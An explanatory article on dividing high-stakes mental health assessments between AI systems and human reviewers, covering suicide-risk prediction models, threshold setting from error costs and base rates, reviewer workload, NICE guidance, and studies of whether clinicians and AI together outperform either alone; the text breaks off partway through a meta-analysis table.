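# Human-in-the-loop assessment: dividing high-stakes decisions between people and AI

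## What it means to have a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an AI system's output affects a case. The output may be a score, a label, a summary, a recommendation or a flag that marks the case for attention. This person, called the reviewer, can accept, change or reject the output. Hospitals, child-protection agencies and courts use this arrangement where a mistake can do lasting harm. Anyone who sets one up has to decide which part of the judgement the system makes, which part the person makes, and who is responsible for the result.

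An assessment here is a judgement about a person, made on incomplete evidence, that leads to action. Screening assesses people who mostly have not asked for help and produces a shortlist for a closer look. Diagnosis determines whether one patient has a condition now. Prediction estimates whether an event will happen later, such as a suicide attempt within the year. A diagnostic interview can correct a wrong screening result within days, but a clinician has to act on a one-year prediction before anyone can check it.

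The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) has used prediction nationally since 2017 in its suicide-prevention programme, REACH VET. An algorithm identifies the patients at highest risk, and a local coordinator then informs their clinicians, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Study shows REACH VET program effective for veterans at high risk*. A second version of the model also takes in military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025). Within two weeks, the provider who has worked most closely with the veteran must make contact, evaluate the risk and discuss what care the veteran needs, according to *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*.

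### In, on and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, people's responses become training data. Writers accordingly use the phrase loosely, some for an annotator who labels training examples and others for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

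In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output takes effect, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the output takes effect but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. If nobody can stop or change the output for the case at hand, people are out of the loop.

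An agreement described by the Utah Department of Commerce would move through all of these arrangements in turn. It allows Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, to have an AI renew prescriptions for maintenance drugs such as SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. Each renewal is a small assessment of whether the patient is stable enough to stay on the same drug. For the first 250 requests, a licensed physician must review each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, so the physician is in the loop. For the next 1,000, the review comes after the prescription goes out, so the reviewer is on the loop. After that, reviewers look only at a random monthly sample. Most renewals then need no human review, so people are close to out of the loop.

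To advance, Legion must show that its AI agrees with the human reviewers in more than 98% of cases in the first phase and 99% in the second. The AI must also hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality or mania, or if the patient asks for a person. Because the AI does the detecting, no one may notice a sign of mania that it misses once the case-by-case reviews stop. The pilot was still a plan when Constantin (2026) reported on it on 2 December 2026 in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*. A separate Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, has already started. It covers 192 drugs, including some for depression, and physicians review the output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

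The term "on the loop" is used in more than one way. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) reserve it for review after the AI has acted. Baum and Laux also include a supervisor who watches live and can step in immediately. The difference matters a great deal to a patient, because a live supervisor can stop a bad renewal, while a reviewer who reads last week's log can at best phone the patient and change how the system handles the next renewal.

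A person can be "in the loop" without improving the decision. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", so a physician who approved all 250 renewals without reading them would still be in the loop. The term describes the person's place in the causal chain. Whether the person does any good there depends, as Baum and Laux say, on capacity, information and authority. It also depends on the reviewer's biases, since reviewers may follow a wrong output despite evidence against it (automation bias) or reject advice from an algorithm that they would have taken from a colleague (algorithm aversion).

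### Which part of the work the AI does

"The AI helps with the assessment" can mean very different things. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages so that engineers could specify how far to automate each one.

| Stage | What an AI might do in mental health care |
| --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Transcribe an interview, collect past records |
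| Analysing it | Turn the answers and records into a risk score |
| Choosing what to do | Recommend a call today instead of a letter next week |
| Acting | Send the message, renew the prescription |

REACH VET automates much of the gathering and analysis of information, while clinicians choose and deliver the care. Legion's system is meant to handle all four stages of a routine renewal.

Each stage can be automated to different degrees. At level 5 of the scale Parasuraman and colleagues use, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that this change turns the gate into a switch, because a clinician who is busy or at lunch holds up the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

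Automating an early stage also changes the later ones. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A clinician who works from a ranked list may decide freely about every patient on it but never think about those missing from it. Not every system should move towards the fourth stage. Poursoltan and colleagues note that human-in-the-loop use may remain the appropriate long-term arrangement for many applications.

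### How often the output is right

Suppose an AI screens 100 people who are depressed and 100 who are not, and it flags 80 of the depressed people and 10 of the others. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag, is 90%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 80 out of 90, or about 89%.

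A clinician reviewing a list of flags mostly wants to know the positive predictive value, but of these measures it carries over least well from one population to another. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the assessed population that has the condition or will have the event. In the example, half the people were depressed, which is not true of any general population. As the base rate falls, there are fewer true cases to find and more people who could be flagged by mistake.

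Suicide is the extreme case. The REACH VET model identified about 6,500 veterans a month, and the VHA expected somewhat more than 89 of them to die by suicide over the following 12 months. That is a positive predictive value of roughly 1.4%, so about 986 of every 1,000 flagged veterans would not die by suicide within the year, although many of them might welcome a call. The predictive value is low because suicide is rare, even though the model is useful for ranking people by risk. NIMH gives the suicide rate in the top 0.1% of predicted risk as 30 times that of VHA patients overall, and the earlier development work had put it at 39 times.

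A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability turn out positive. Calibration lets a reviewer take the probabilities at face value, but it does not ensure that the model can tell cases apart. In a population where one adult in ten is depressed, a model that gave everyone a 10% probability would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a reviewer choose whom to phone.

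### Uncertainty, and who decides what is true

A score of 50% can arise in two ways. The patient may have skipped half the questionnaire, in which case ten minutes of conversation would settle the matter. Or the record may be complete, but the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet, such as a divorce or a lost job. More information reduces the uncertainty in the first case but does little in the second. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatory. The boundary is rarely sharp in practice, because it depends on what people can find out, but it still matters for dividing work between people and AI. Passing an uncertain case to a clinician helps only if the clinician can get information the model lacks or can read the same evidence better.

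All these measures depend on a reference standard, the finding that is treated as the truth. For a suspicious lump, this can be a biopsy, but for depression it is usually a clinician's judgement after an interview, because no laboratory test can confirm the diagnosis. A sensitivity of 80% then means that the AI flagged 80% of the people whom clinicians judged to be depressed, and some of the AI's apparent errors may be the clinicians' mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study outside psychiatry in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the two disagreed, the AI was right in nearly half the cases.

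The standard used to judge outcomes can bias a comparison between people and a formal method. In 1941, Wittman compared a 30-item scale with a hospital's psychiatric staff in predicting how patients with schizophrenia would fare after electroshock therapy. Staff judged the outcomes at a meeting. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, infer that this probably inflated the psychiatrists' score, because the staff were partly judging their own predictions. The scale still did much better. Among the 56 patients whose illness went into remission, it had predicted the outcome correctly for 90% and the psychiatrists for 52%.

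### Two older arguments

Wittman's was one of the early entries in a long contest. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the field in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked a narrow question: given a set of facts about a person, does an expert who weighs them in the head predict better than a formula? About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and in every one the formula did as well or better. (Meehl had scored one of them for the clinicians, but a later correction made it a tie.)

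Forty years later, Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, where "clearly" means a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50%. The two were about equally accurate in another 64, and clinicians were more accurate in 8. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, so the result is harder to attribute to clinicians knowing less. The 8 exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they do not identify a kind of case that could safely be reserved for human judgement.

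These studies compare only ways of combining facts, which is the analysis stage in Parasuraman and colleagues' scheme, and people often gathered those facts. Wittman's scale used ratings that drew on psychiatric examination, some as impressionistic as whether a patient's character was anal-erotic or oral-erotic. Comparing a formula with a clinician also doesn't show how well the clinician does after seeing the formula's answer. Grove and Meehl dismissed colleagues who said they simply used both methods. They argued that a clinician with one patient and one set of facts still has to combine the facts one way or the other.

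Meehl's evidence is a reason to hand more of the analysis to a machine. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined how automation affects the people who still have to operate the system. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that includes the rare emergencies. Emergencies require more skill than normal operation, but the operator now has less, because skill fades without use and people come to know a process only by working with it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants managed because the people monitoring them were former manual operators, who had practice that their successors would never get.

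Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, it is unclear how the operator can judge that one of its decisions is wrong.

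Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, and offered more an argument with scattered evidence than a test. The point about practice applies more readily to clinicians than the one about vigilance, because a clinician on the phone to a patient is not watching a dial. If a service lets software clear all the straightforward cases, it will eventually have clinicians who have seen few of them.

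### A clinic that screens 10,000 adults

A hypothetical clinic that screens 10,000 adults for depression makes the trade-offs easier to count. Each adult fills in a questionnaire, and an AI uses the answers and the person's health record to estimate the probability that they are depressed. The AI flags everyone whose probability is above a threshold. A clinician then phones each flagged adult and decides whether to offer a full diagnostic assessment, arrange urgent help or close the case.

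The clinic has a human in the loop only for the adults the AI flags, though its managers would probably say simply that they have one. Nothing happens to a flagged adult until a clinician has called. Unflagged adults, usually a much larger group, get no call. No person reads their answers, and the AI's output, "no action needed", takes effect by itself.

The clinic has also given the AI a job for which the evidence is less settled. The Centre for Mental Health's *Digital and AI tools in mental health care*, a British briefing from November 2026, finds that there is an established evidence base for tools that support human contact without replacing it. Those tools respond to a need that a clinician or support worker has already identified, whereas the clinic's AI identifies the need itself, and the threshold determines which of the 10,000 adults a clinician will ever speak to.

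## Setting the threshold: base rates, costs of error and reviewers' time

The right threshold depends on what a flag triggers. At the clinic a flag triggers a phone call, which takes half an hour and may cause some worry for an adult who is not depressed. If a flag sent the police to the door or led to an involuntary admission, someone could lose a job or their trust in doctors because of a false alarm. A score that justifies the call may be far too low to justify the admission, so the clinic has to decide what a flag will trigger before it sets the threshold. An AI whose scores are used for several actions needs a threshold for each.

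### The rule for acting

Suppose the AI gives an adult a probability p of being depressed. Phoning an adult who is not depressed is a false alarm (a false positive), with a cost of C_FP. Failing to phone one who is depressed is a miss (a false negative), with a cost of C_FN. A call has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since it is a mistake only if the adult is well. Leaving the adult alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The call is the better choice when

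p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Among adults at exactly 5%, the clinic would make 20 calls to reach one who is depressed, and would accept the 19 needless calls. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to put a sum of money on a year of untreated depression. The base rate does not appear in the formula because a well-calibrated probability already reflects it. If depression became more common, more adults would score above 5%, but the threshold would stay the same.

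The harm of a miss is easy to overstate, because it includes only the harm that a call would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm of the illness. If phoning people at risk of suicide prevented one death in ten, a miss would count as a tenth of a death on average, and the threshold would be roughly ten times as high as if every call worked. If the calls did nothing, no probability would justify making them. The formula also assumes that the clinician who phones reaches the right answer, although more elaborate rules can account for the reviewer's own error rate.

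When a flag leads to a more expensive action, a larger share of flags must be correct to justify the cost. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic evaluation of suicide prediction in US primary care. If a flag led to a safety plan and phone calls, the model was worth its cost when at least 0.8% of flagged patients would go on to attempt suicide. If it led to cognitive behavioural therapy, the figure was 1.7%.

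### Who sets the costs

Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody chose that ratio. If a developer ships software that labels adults "depressed" at a predicted probability of 50% or above, a clinic that keeps this setting is treating a miss as no worse than a needless phone call. Another method, Youden's index, picks the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. For a well-calibrated model, that threshold is the base rate. This treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm if 5% of adults are depressed, and 999 times as bad for an event that affects 1 person in 1,000. The ratio then depends on how rare the condition is, not on how much harm it does.

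A developer cannot know what a call costs this clinic or how long its patients already wait. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a better procedure, in which the clinical team sees the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and then chooses one. But clinicians may not be the right people to choose alone, because every false alarm makes work for them and they seldom hear about misses. Patients bear the harm of both errors, so they should have a say in the ratio. The clinic's managers should record the ratio and their reasons for it so that someone can dispute it later.

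The threshold also means little if the probabilities are wrong. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 models and found that developers had assessed calibration for only 9%. For 41 models, developers had rebalanced the training data so that the rare outcome looked more common than it was, and they corrected the probabilities afterwards for just one. A prediction of 50% from an uncorrected model could correspond to a real risk of a few per cent.

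Even a carefully built model can become poorly calibrated when it is used on a new population. OxSATS, a tool developed on Swedish data, estimates the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model*, applied it to 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after harming themselves. It still ranked them by risk fairly well, but it predicted about 75% more suicides than occurred. Until the model was recalibrated on local data, a hospital that set its threshold at a predicted risk of 1% would have been acting at an actual risk nearer 0.6%.

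### What the base rate does to the flags

Suppose that 5% of the clinic's 10,000 adults are depressed, and that the AI's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% at the chosen threshold. The table compares the result with that for an event that happens to 1 in 1,000 adults, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

| | Depression (5%) | Rare event (0.1%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases | 500 | 10 |
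| True cases flagged | 450 | 9 |
| True cases missed | 50 | 1 |
| False alarms | 950 | 999 |
| Total flagged | 1,400 | 1,008 |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 0.9% |

The clinicians would have about as many false alarms to deal with in either case, but the depression flags would lead them to 450 people who need help and the rare-event flags to 9.

Whether the flags are worth acting on depends again on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed case of depression as 19, phoning nobody would cause 500 × 19 = 9,500 units. Phoning everybody would also cause 9,500, one for each adult who is not depressed. Phoning only the flagged adults would cause 950 + (50 × 19) = 1,900, so using the AI's flags reduces the harm by four-fifths.

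With the rare event and the same ratio, the clinic would do better to switch the AI off, because phoning nobody would cause 190 units of harm and acting on the flags would cause 1,018. There are 111 false alarms for every hit, so acting on the flags does less harm only when a miss is more than 111 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that many false alarms if a short phone call could prevent a death, but fewer would if a false alarm meant a night on a locked ward.

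### When there are not enough hours

If each call takes half an hour with the notes, calling all 1,400 people the AI flags would take 700 hours. Suppose the clinic's clinicians have 350. The clinic could halve the length of the calls, but then a clinician would have less chance of learning anything that was not in the AI's data. It could let a waiting list build up, but some depressed adults would wait months. It could send a second questionnaire first and phone only the people whose answers are still worrying, though some of the most unwell won't return it. It could hire more clinicians. Or it could raise the threshold until the AI flags only 700 people.

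Raising the threshold at least means that clinicians use their hours on the most likely cases. If they worked through the 1,400 names in alphabetical order until time ran out, they would reach about 225 depressed adults. Suppose that 380 of the 700 highest-scoring adults are depressed, which is plausible for an AI this accurate. By calling only those 700, the clinic misses 120 depressed adults instead of the 50 it would miss if it called all 1,400. It avoids 630 false alarms but misses 70 more people, which is nine false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The clinic is therefore acting as if a miss were at most nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if its managers wrote down a different ratio. One in ten of the people it dropped is depressed, twice the 5% at which the managers thought a call worthwhile. The managers can tell whoever funds the clinic that another 350 hours would find 70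 more depressed adults, at five hours each.

Some researchers start from the workload instead. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that an intensive care team agree on an "alert budget" before anyone trains the model. In its example, an AI scores the patients in 20 beds six times a day and flags 5% of the scores, which makes six alerts a day. At a positive predictive value of 20%, about five of those alerts need no action. If the staff will tolerate only two alerts a day and want at least one in three to need action (a positive predictive value of at least 33%), the AI can flag no more than 1.7% of scores. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care, similarly ties the threshold to the share of patients who trigger an alert. An alert budget protects staff from alarm fatigue but doesn't account for missed cases, so a service that uses one should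 still work out how many cases will go unflagged.

In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) estimated how many alerts a suicide risk model would have produced at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 4.3 million members. They applied the model, which predicts suicide attempts within 90 days, to a year of mental health visits, about 1.4 million in all.

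| Visits flagged | Median alerts per day |
| --- | --- |
| Top 5% of scores | 162 |
| Top 1% | 14 |
| Top 0.5% | 4 |

At the top 5%, the model caught 41% of the attempts, and 6.4% of its alerts were correct. So about 10 of the 162 daily alerts would have preceded an attempt. At half an hour each, the alerts would have taken clinicians across the region 81 hours a day, compared with 7 hours at the top 1%.

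Much of that load came from repeat alerts for the same people, since the median patient had 11 visits. When Kline-Simon and colleagues counted only each patient's first visit, the median number of alerts at the top 5% threshold fell from 162 a day to 2. A rule for repeat alerts can therefore save more work than a higher threshold, though a service that silences them would need another way to notice that a patient has got worse. Kline-Simon and colleagues also caution that the effectiveness of the interventions that follow an alert is uncertain, which makes it hard to estimate the harm from a missed case.

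### How well models predict suicide

No suicide model in ordinary use combines 90% sensitivity with 90% specificity, as the invented clinic's AI does. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, the models flagged 45% of the people who died by suicide and left 95% of the others unflagged. At a base rate of 0.7%, the positive predictive value was 6%. For self-harm that needed hospital treatment, the sensitivity was 46% and the positive predictive value was 17%.

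Some published figures look much better because of how the researchers chose their sample. In a case-control study, they pick a group of people who harmed themselves and a group who did not, often in equal numbers, so the base rate in the data can be 50%. The pooled sensitivity for self-harm in these studies was 82%.

Spittal and colleagues also worked out what a typical model could achieve in different populations, using the likelihood ratio. This is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, and it gives the number by which a flag multiplies the odds. The clinic's AI has a likelihood ratio of 90%/10% = 9, so it turns odds of 1 to 19 into 9 to 19, or 32%. The real models came out between 6.5 and 9.9. With a ratio of 10, the results would be:

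| Event within a year | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The bottom row is less encouraging than it looks, because a hospital mostly wants to know about the next few days or weeks, and the base rate is lower over a shorter period. For example, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of discharge from a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks.

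Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the older paper scales and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. Predictions were similarly poor in a 1983 study by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny, which Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) recount in *Pokorny's complaint*. In that study, 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false alarms, and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group.

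Seyedsalehi and colleagues are more hopeful, and single out five models that predicted well on new data. They judge a model largely by how well it ranks people and whether its probabilities are accurate, while Spittal and colleagues put more weight on how it performs once someone sets a threshold. As with REACH VET, a model can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Both reviews found the research weak. Only 14 of the 167 models in Seyedsalehi and colleagues' review had been tested on outside data, and Spittal and colleagues rated just three of their 53 studies at low risk of bias.

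In an early test under live conditions, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) had a model score 77,973 adult patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee in 2019 and 2020 without showing clinicians the results (*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*). In the highest-scoring of eight groups, 1 in 271 people attempted suicide within 30 days and 1 in 23 had suicidal thoughts on record. This group accounted for more than a third of all the attempts. Among psychiatric patients, however, the model had a 54% chance of ranking someone who attempted suicide above someone who did not, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

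Walsh and colleagues considered 1 in 271 workable, and noted that cholesterol screening had once required 418 people to prevent one cardiac death. This comparison is too favourable to the model, because the cholesterol figure counts deaths prevented and the Vanderbilt figure counts attempts that took place. A better argument is that the next step is quick. They assume that asking a patient about suicide takes a minute on average, so asking 271 patients would take about four and a half hours, and on the study's figures the clinician would also meet about 12 people with suicidal thoughts. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a later randomised trial of alerts, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 2%, the lower limit of the top risk group in the earlier validation. That implies that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio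 they did not discuss.

### The English guidance and the reply to it

*Self-harm* (2024), from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, tells professionals not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm in people who have harmed themselves, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. The guideline says staff should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe. Mental health professionals should also write a "risk formulation", an account of how the person's difficulties and strengths fit together.

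NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) reports that the committee's main worry was that services would use a low score to withhold care. Committee members had seen services refuse treatments to people who were not "high risk". They accepted that some clinicians find the tools a useful supplement, but judged the harms to be greater. They had almost no direct evidence. The review found no study that compared using a tool with not using one, and the two studies it included compared assessments by different kinds of staff.

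In 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended this position to all mental health practitioners in England. As evidence that prediction fails, it cites the finding that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated low or no risk at their last contact. This is good evidence that a low rating does not make it safe to turn someone away. Judging whether the ratings are worthless also requires knowing what share of all patients were rated low or no risk. If that share were 97%, the other 3% of patients would account for 20% of the suicides, and their suicide rate would be about eight times that of the patients rated low or no risk.

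In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) object that NICE drew firm conclusions from its committee's experience and then declined to recommend further research. They argue that services already deny people care based on clinicians' judgement, and that nobody has tested whether a tool makes this more or less common. They also don't want hospitals to adopt the models before someone has measured their effect on patients. Both sides have some stake in the outcome, since Fazel helped to develop OxSATS and Nav Kapur, one of Spittal's co-authors, led research on which NHS England based its approach.

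A narrower reply to the guidance is that staff can use a score to start a conversation without using it to decide anything. Colin Walsh, who created the Vanderbilt model, described it to Vanderbilt University Medical Center as "a first pass" that might suggest whom to screen further in places where staff seldom raise the subject of suicide. When the model is used this way, a false alarm takes up a few minutes, and people without a flag get the care they would have had anyway. Spittal and colleagues rejected even this two-stage use, because the model would miss more than half of the people it was meant to find. It also met only one of 12 accepted principles for a screening programme in full and another in part. They would rather give every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a needs assessment and effective aftercare.

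That objection is strongest where a service can assess everyone, as hospitals should after self-harm. It is weaker in a neurology or surgical clinic where nobody would otherwise ask about suicide. But whether a score only prompts conversations or also rations care depends on how many hours reviewers have. If the invented clinic used a suicide score to move some adults to the front of the list for its 350 hours of calls, others would drop off the end and go without care because of the score.

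## Testing whether person and AI together beat either alone

The threshold formula assumed that the clinician who phones a flagged adult reaches the right answer. Clinicians also make mistakes, and an AI's output can prevent some and cause others. Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Doing better than the person alone is a much easier standard, which researchers call augmentation. A vendor who tells a clinic that "doctors did better with our software" is describing augmentation. To judge complementarity, the clinic also needs to know how the software did without a doctor.

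### Winning the disagreements

Suppose an AI and a clinician separately judge the same 10,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI gets 85% right and the clinician gets 75% right. Their errors are independent, so the clinician is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the AI gets wrong than on the others.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 6,375 | 2,125 |
| AI wrong | 1,125 | 375 |

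The clinician and the AI disagree on 3,250 cases, or 32.5%. If the clinician keeps every answer the AI agrees with, only these cases can change the result. The AI is right in 2,125 of them (65.4%), so a clinician who always deferred to the AI would score 85%, the same as the AI. To beat the AI, the clinician has to pick the right answer in more than 65.4% of the disagreements. A clinician who always picked correctly would score 96%, and one who tossed a coin would score 80%.

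People do not seem to be good at this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from 10 datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right. If the clinician in the example behaved like this, they would pick the right side in half of the disagreements, no better than the coin, and finish at 80%. That is five points better than the clinician alone and five points worse than the AI alone.

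Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) turn this reasoning into a test in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They consider pairs that always keep an answer both members share. Such a pair achieves complementarity only if, in disagreements where it adopts the person's answer, that answer is right more often than wrong, and the same holds where it adopts the AI's. If the AI is more accurate overall, it is enough to check the disagreements in which the pair adopted the person's answer.

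The test was applied to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. In a study of knee MRI scans, radiologists kept their answer 440 times when the AI disagreed, and were right 202 times, fewer than half. Their accuracy rose from 76% alone to 77% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 80%. In a study of colonoscopy videos, endoscopists kept their answer 1,205 times when the AI disagreed, and were right 954 times. Their accuracy rose from 77% alone to 80% with the AI, which scored 73% alone.

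Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven datasets, and in all three the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was better than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI suppresses people's own judgement, but their counts suggest almost the opposite. In the MRI study, radiologists kept a wrong answer 238 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. The other three datasets where the AI was better show the same pattern, so the main problem was that clinicians deferred too rarely to the better AI. All four used a simulated AI, and clinicians might treat a system they know from daily work differently.

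### When both make the same mistakes

Errors are rarely independent in practice. A man who plays down his symptoms on a questionnaire may also play them down on the phone, and then the AI and the clinician will both miss his depression. Because they agree, nothing prompts a further review. In the next table, the AI stays at 85% and the clinician at 75%, and only the number of mistakes they share changes.

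| Cases both get wrong | Cases they disagree on | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Best possible score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 375 (independent errors) | 3,250 | 65% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 100% | 85% |

As the number of shared mistakes increases, the best possible score falls, and the clinician has to do better in the disagreements just to match the AI. In the bottom row, the clinician makes every mistake the AI makes and 1,000 others, so the pair cannot beat the AI however they resolve their disagreements. A clinician who sees the patient differently from the AI can therefore help the pair more than a more accurate clinician who makes the same mistakes as the AI.

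The best possible score is not quite a hard limit, because a reviewer may reconsider an answer even when the AI agrees with it. In the colonoscopy data, endoscopists corrected 245 of the 1,371 mistakes they had at first shared with the AI. They also abandoned 173 correct answers that the AI had agreed with.

### Why confidence does not settle it

An obvious way to resolve a disagreement is to go with whoever is more confident. This can fail badly even if both are well calibrated. Suppose the AI and a clinician each estimate the probability of depression for 100 people:

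| People | AI's probability | Clinician's probability | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 80% | 80% | Depressed |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | Not depressed |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | Not depressed |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | Depressed |

The AI gives 75 people an 80% probability of being depressed, and 60 of them are. It gives another 25 people a 40% probability, and 10 of them are. The AI is therefore perfectly calibrated, and the clinician is too. If each classifies anyone above 50% as depressed, each is right about 75 people. But if they always go with whichever of them is more confident, they are right about only 60, and averaging their probabilities gives the same result. The AI's 80% is accurate for the 75 people as a group, but not for the ones about whom the clinician disagrees.

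Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns two parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no can do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. The one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party that gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, but 95% is not enough. This supports a modest role for the reviewer, who would let the AI's answer stand except where it is obviously wrong. Meehl called such exceptions "broken leg" cases, because a formula that predicts an evening out is no use if the person has just broken a leg.

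Complementarity is still possible under the theorem, but calibration alone cannot guarantee it. Peng and colleagues find that independent errors can help, as can data on how both parties' predictions relate to the outcome. Someone who had kept records of cases like the 100 above would notice that nobody is depressed when the AI and the clinician disagree, and that everybody is when both predict 40%. With that knowledge the pair could be right every time, but a clinic that keeps only the final decision would not have the data to find the pattern.

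It also matters whether the clinician knows anything the AI does not. Suppose the AI gives a woman a 70% probability of depression, and a clinician who is right 75% of the time, whether or not the patient is depressed, also thinks she is depressed. If the clinician formed that view from separate evidence, such as a conversation, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 88%. If the clinician only read the questionnaire and record that the AI used, 88% is too high, because it counts the same evidence twice.

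Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that double-counting of this kind can spoil the combined prediction even when the AI is perfectly calibrated. They also tested this effect on images of skin lesions, with simulated clinicians. When the clinician knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, none of which the AI had, a better-calibrated AI led to better combined predictions. When the clinician saw only the same image as the AI, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated AI.

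### What the experiments have found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the usual starting point. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

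| Comparison | Pooled effect (g) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

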